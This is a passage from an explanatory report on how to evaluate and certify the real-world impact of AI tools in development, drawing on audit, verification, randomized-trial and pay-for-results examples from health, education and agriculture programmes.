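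The audience's ability to see the problem varies most. Someone who asks for a letter can judge the result, but patients can't easily judge a diagnosis, and even professional investors struggle to judge AI companies. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, in which only 27 percent felt they had in-house expertise in responsible AI and 14 percent rated their own ability to assess risk as good. People harmed by a system they never use, like the families who would have lived in a blocked housing development, may not know that AI was involved, and they don't appear in the AI developer's logs.

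The argument is therefore weak for a coding assistant that programmers choose, pay for and can test on their own work, but strong for claims about health, learning, loneliness or the climate, where users can't see the result or the harm falls on other people. The British government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* takes a similar view of the remedy, saying that the main principles of evaluation are the same for AI as for any other government programme.

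### Asking the people who were meant to benefit

The simplest safeguard is to ask the recipients, who have nothing to gain from an inflated count. Household surveys showed that Gavi's vaccination figures were too high, and interviews in Zimbabwe found men whose clinic records listed an operation they had never had.

Checking reports can be expensive. In *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health*, Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman (2019) collected the costs of checks in several programmes that paid clinics for results. Benin, which sent community groups to make surprise visits and trace patients, spent about 30 cents on checks for every dollar of bonuses. Burundi also surveyed households but visited only a sample of clinics, and its checks took about 1 percent of the programme's total budget. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they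 have different bases, but the design of the checks clearly has a large effect on their cost.

To evaluate an AI tool in a clinic, an evaluator could phone a random sample of patients rather than the nurses, whose bosses want the tool to succeed. A survey inside an app would be much cheaper, but it would miss people who never used the app and people who gave up on it, who are probably the least satisfied. A household survey reaches both groups, which is a good reason to pay for one occasionally.

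### Aiming audits at risky records

Auditors can save money by choosing carefully where to look. From 2012 to 2014, Zambia paid clinics in ten rural districts fees for services to mothers and children. Grover and colleagues compared the 2013 reports of 140 clinics, 35 of them outside the scheme, with the clinics' own records. They classed a clinic as over-reporting in a quarter if its reports would have earned at least 10 percent more than its records supported. Between 15 and 23 percent of clinics over-reported in each quarter, but 58 percent did not do so in any quarter.

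The same clinics tended to do it again. Of the 26 that over-reported in the first quarter, 15 did so in the second, when the total was 21. Auditors who spent the second quarter revisiting those 26 clinics would have caught 15 of the 21. If they had picked 26 clinics at random, they would on average have caught

26 × 21/140 = 3.9

The advantage was smaller by the end of the year. Revisiting the 32 clinics that over-reported in the third quarter would have caught 14 in the fourth, compared with about 6 if clinics had been chosen at random. Grover and colleagues also trained several statistical models to predict which clinics would over-report. The best model, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, outperformed random sampling.

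Better targeting can also pay for itself. If a visit costs c, the fine for over-reporting is s, and a share p of the visited clinics are over-reporting, the net cost per visit is

c − ps

If an audit visit costs $500 and the fine is $1,000, the net cost per visit is $300 when auditors find over-reporting at one clinic in five, and zero when they find it at one in two. But the fine only moves money from the clinic to the health system, so the real gain is that other clinics have more reason to report honestly.

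Zambia's auditors, like those in Burkina Faso, relied on the clinics' own registers, so they would have missed any patients the clinics invented. A clinic with a clean record would have little to fear if auditors visited only past offenders. One scheme that Grover and colleagues tested is a sensible compromise, in which half of the audits go to past offenders and half to clinics chosen at random from the rest.

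AI logs suit this method well. An evaluator could flag clinics where staff open the tool in long batches every evening, or where thirty patients have nearly identical notes, and then phone those patients. The developer would have to share the logs with the evaluator, and a funder can make that a condition of the grant.

### Checking the checkers

Verifiers can be careless or corrupt too, so some programmes check their work. In Côte d'Ivoire, three national agencies verify clinics' reports each month, and an outside firm, Ginger International, has rechecked a sample since 2020. In *Counter-verification in performance-based financing* (2025), Kiendrébéogo, Bediakon and colleagues analysed the firm's reports on its first 14 rounds of visits.

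Three years of rechecking did not clearly narrow the differences between the first check and the second. The programme tolerates differences of up to 10 percent, but the average for the number of services at hospitals was 22.5 percent. That difference was 32 percent in the first round, fell within the tolerance in the fourth, rose back to 32 percent by the twelfth, and ended at 13 percent. Smaller clinics were within the tolerance in only four of the 14 rounds. The firm chose clinics partly by how risky they seemed, so some of the movement may reflect which ones it visited.

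The main cause was poor record-keeping. Registers were missing or incomplete, some papers lay on the floor in corridors, and no clinic had a trained archivist. A few documents looked suspicious, such as invoices written in more than one ink. Many problems came back because nobody had acted on the recommendations from earlier rounds. Some of the research team had worked on the rechecks, which might have biased them in the firm's favour, but two researchers with no role in the programme did the analysis.

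A second check can show that the first one is unreliable, but it can't provide the shelves or trained clerks needed to keep good records. For AI, an outsider could do the second check by rerunning a sample of a developer's tests or asking different doctors to mark some of the answers. AI companies have enough storage for their records, but they replace their models. Nobody can repeat a test if the company hasn't kept the exact version of the model, its instructions and the answers it gave.

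### Paying for independently tested results

The Educate Girls bond, which ran in Rajasthan, India, from 2015 to 2018, tied payment to an estimate of impact. The charity Educate Girls sends volunteers into villages to enrol girls in school and teach children basic reading and arithmetic. The UBS Optimus Foundation provided about $270,000 up front for the work. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation promised to repay it, with a return if the results were good enough. Learning determined 80 percent of the payment and girls' enrolment the rest.

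IDinsight, a research organisation that earned nothing extra from good results, ran the tests. It randomly assigned villages to receive the programme or go without, then compared the children's learning. The payer paid only for the difference, so the charity gained nothing from improvements that happened in every village. After two years the charity was only about halfway to its learning target. It responded by grouping children by ability, visiting absent children at home and adding lessons. By the end, children in its villages had gained 8,940 more learning levels than the comparison children, which was 160 percent of the target of 5,592. The charity also enrolled 92 percent of the girls it had listed as out of school, against a target of 79 percent. UBS Optimus got its money back with a return of 15 percent a year.

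This is one of the best examples of a target that worked, but it doesn't show whether the payment caused the success. No other charity did the same work with the same tests and an ordinary grant, a comparison that was very informative in Nigeria. The enrolment result also had no comparison group, so some of the girls might have enrolled anyway. The test covered only basic skills, and testing thousands of children costs a lot for a programme of this size.

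A ministry could buy an AI tutor on similar terms, paying for learning gains beyond those in schools without the tutor and having an outside company run the tests. The developer could update its model as often as it liked, because payment would depend on what pupils learned rather than on the model version. Pupils would have to work without AI and take some of the tests months later, or the ministry might pay for answers that pupils could not produce by themselves.

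### Several indicators, or secret ones

The multitask model implies that adding a rough measure of a neglected task can help more than measuring the main one precisely. For an AI tutor, a funder might combine test scores with pupils' motivation and their scores a month after they lose access to the tutor. This costs more, and the funder has to set each measure's weight in advance, or the developer will emphasize whichever measure came out best.

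Another approach is to hide the test questions, since developers can train on questions they know, deliberately or by accident. Evaluators used to have to either show their questions to the developer or obtain a copy of the model, which few companies would give them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes a way around this. Google placed one of its smaller Gemini models in a sealed computing environment, and Singapore's AI safety institute and other partners supplied confidential tests to run there. Google cannot see the questions, and the evaluators cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

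The environment runs on Google's cloud service, so evaluators depend on cryptographic proof that the company being tested cannot look inside, which is much better than relying on its word. But secret questions protect only a test score, and a developer that knows the subject of the test can still train on similar questions. A funder that wants to hide some of its criteria from charities could follow the example of school exams, where pupils know the syllabus but not the questions.

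### Trials and groups kept without the tool

Researchers can also mislead readers by choosing results after seeing them. If a trial of a useless tool measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

Preregistration means publishing the main outcome and the analysis method before collecting the data. The researchers in the Kenyan clinic trial had named treatment failure as their main outcome, so they could not quietly replace it with note quality, which had improved.

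Governments can run such trials before they buy. *Brazil Tested EduTech AI in Schools Before Buying. Will Gates?* (Vota, 2026) describes how Brazilian officials let the economists Bruno Ferman, Lycia Lima and Flavio Riva randomly choose which of 178 public schools received Letrus, an AI tool that comments on pupils' essays. The economists found that essay scores rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, and that a version with extra feedback from human graders did no better. The gain was small, but the officials learned that they did not need to pay for the graders.

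The usual objection to trials is that AI products change faster than anyone can finish one. Developers therefore prefer offline tests, which score a new version on stored questions before any user sees it. *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), an article by a product manager at Spotify, concludes that such tests can replace experiments on real users only under strong assumptions, which are hard to verify and can stop holding. It also shows that a noisy experiment can make a good test look bad. In one example, a test explains 60 percent of the variation in real results but appears to explain only 24 percent, as would happen if only 40 percent of the measured variation were real and the rest were noise (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24).

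IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* proposes a cycle. After checking that the product works, the developer runs a trial to estimate its impact, then improves it with quick experiments, using substitute measures where necessary. The developer runs another trial once the product, its users or the world has changed enough. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* warns funders against demanding impact evaluations too early. The two positions are compatible if "too early" means before the product works and people use it, but not if it means before the product stops changing, because the product will keep changing.

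A developer can also leave a randomly chosen group without the tool and continuously compare it with everyone else, who receives the tool and its updates. Keeping the group small means fewer patients go without the tool, but it makes the comparison less precise. If 500 of 10,000 patients go without, the margin of error is about 2.3 times as wide as with an even split. Those patients also benefit later if the tool works. Rolling the tool out to clinics in random order, as Horizon1000 could, adds no further delay, but the comparison ends when the last clinic joins.

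### The playbook for AI in development

In December 2025 about 30 experts met to agree on how to evaluate generative AI in poorer countries. Engineers tended to test the model and ignore its impact, while economists often measured impact without testing the model. The meeting led to the *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which the Center for Global Development published with IDinsight and the Agency Fund, a group that gives nonprofits money and technical help. The table shows the playbook's four levels, with FarmerChat, an AI adviser for small farmers, as an example. The figures come from the Center's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*. The chief executive of Digital Green, which makes FarmerChat, co-wrote that paper.

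| Level and question | Minimum standard | FarmerChat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the system perform as intended? | 30 to 50 model questions and answers, expert review, a safety measure and a pass mark set in advance | On one crop test, the share of correct advice it retrieved rose from 0.26 to above 0.5 |
| 2. Do people use it and come back? | Counts of first and repeated use, and experiments with improvements | 21% more people completed sign-up after Digital Green cut the long registration form |
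| 3. Does it change what users think, feel and do? | One measure of behaviour, a short survey, a warning sign of harm and an outside check | About 7 in 10 users in a Kenyan survey said they had acted on its advice |
| 4. Does it improve lives? | A comparison with what would have happened otherwise, a large enough sample, fixed versions and cost data | Randomized trials are under way |

Success at each level is necessary for success at the next, but not sufficient. A tool that gives bad answers will lose its users, and a tool without users can't help anyone, but good answers and loyal users don't guarantee better harvests. FarmerChat reaches about 1.6 million farmers. An advertisement that multiplied that number by the survey's seven-tenths to claim more than a million changed farms would be impact washing. The survey covered users in one country, relied on what they reported, and did not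 ask what they would have done with advice from a neighbour. Digital Green treats the result only as a reason to fund a trial, which is a good use of such a number.

Even experiments at the second level need careful interpretation. Farmers asked 31 percent more questions after a phone company stopped charging for the mobile data, which suggests that cost was keeping poorer users away. Users who looked at visual stories had longer sessions, but Digital Green acknowledges that they might have stayed longer because they were confused.

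The minimum standards are modest enough to be practical for a small charity. But a system that gives a dangerous answer once in every 100 replies has a 67 percent chance (0.99⁴⁰) of getting through 40 test questions without giving one. The playbook also recommends deliberately trying to make the system fail, which should find some of these errors. For the fourth level, it recommends outcome tests that nobody can game and, ideally, outside evaluators.

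Developers mostly evaluate themselves on the first three levels. Staff of several companies and charities that make such tools, including Penda Health and Digital Green, helped write the playbook. An early version drew on a support scheme for nonprofits that the Agency Fund and the Center for Global Development ran with OpenAI. The staff's experience probably made the advice more useful, but their involvement becomes a conflict of interest if funders start to treat the levels as grades. A charity that needs a high retention figure for its next grant could make its chatbot more addictive. The playbook treats people outside the programme mainly as a problem for the trial, because the tool may spread to the comparison group. Harm to non-users would need a separate measure.

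Use of the playbook has spread faster than evidence of impact. In December 2026 the Center for Global Development's *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduced case studies for organisations that wanted to see how others applied it. But J-PAL's *AI Evidence Playbook* notes that few studies of AI in the social sector have been completed so far.

### Certifying AI for proven benefit

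Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council, propose that independent bodies certify AI systems. They reviewed ten existing schemes, including the EU's AI Act and a Swiss consumer label, and found that none required evidence that a system benefits the people it serves. A company could meet every rule on risk and still sell a useless system. Honest developers also can't prove that their products are better, so buyers discount every claim equally. The same problem drives better impact funds out of the market.

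Their scheme would assess systems in real use, measure benefits as well as risks, and give buyers results they can compare. Its lowest tier would rely on evidence that many companies already produce, and higher tiers would require stronger proof of good outcomes. They take the idea of tiers partly from medicine, which ranks expert opinion below randomized trials, and partly from LEED, an American rating for green buildings. They answer the objection that companies lack the necessary data by pointing out that leading developers already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records. This is true, but most of those records concern risk and the model's behaviour, so they could support the lowest tier but not a claim of benefit.

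The demand for comparable results is the riskiest part, because meeting it requires a standardized metric tied to funding. Aid agencies have wanted one for decades, and the Center for Global Development's *Bracing for Impact* still finds no measure of impact that works across different sectors. A score that ranked an AI tutor against a tool for diagnosing tuberculosis would mostly reflect the weights its designers chose. Developers would learn which points were easiest to earn. Studies of LEED have found that buildings' scores bunch just above the threshold for each certification level.

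A certifier could avoid much of this by certifying a claim instead of a product. A certificate might state that a particular version of a tutor raised the maths scores of 12-year-olds by 0.1 standard deviations over a year, compared with the same lessons without it, and give the margin of error. Buyers could compare the tutor with other maths tutors but not with medical tools. The certificate would expire after a fixed period or a major change to the model, and the developer would have to keep a comparison group to renew it. Developers would also have to register every trial before it started, because otherwise they could run several and submit only the best.

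Who pays the certifier matters as much as what it measures. Papakonstantinou and colleagues acknowledge that the industry could capture certifiers, and ask for public-interest governance and regular comparisons between certifiers. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests a more specific remedy. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, much as carbon developers choose and pay theirs. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) tested a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories they audited polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar fund.

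The certificate also has to influence someone's decision. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that many buyers choose by price, speed or brand, and they want governments, insurers and investors to ask for certificates. Governments have the most leverage. According to the Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services*, public purchasing in low- and middle-income countries is about $5.4 trillion a year, though AI is still a small part of it. But if governments buy only certified tools, small developers that can't afford a trial will lose out to large ones. Public funders could pay for their trials, and a government could buy an uncertified tool for a limited number of schools on condition that the tool is tested there.

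Some of the institutions are starting to appear. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law that sets up a pilot for independent organisations to verify the safety and governance of AI systems, but not their benefit. The Independent AI Evaluation Foundation launched in New York in September. At the launch, UNICEF's head of advocacy, Lily Caprani, argued that evaluators should ask whether children who use AI are "actually learning and flourishing" (UNICEF, *Putting children at the centre of independent AI evaluation*, 2026). A certifier could test learning within a school year, but flourishing would take longer to assess, and parents and children would first have to agree on what to measure.
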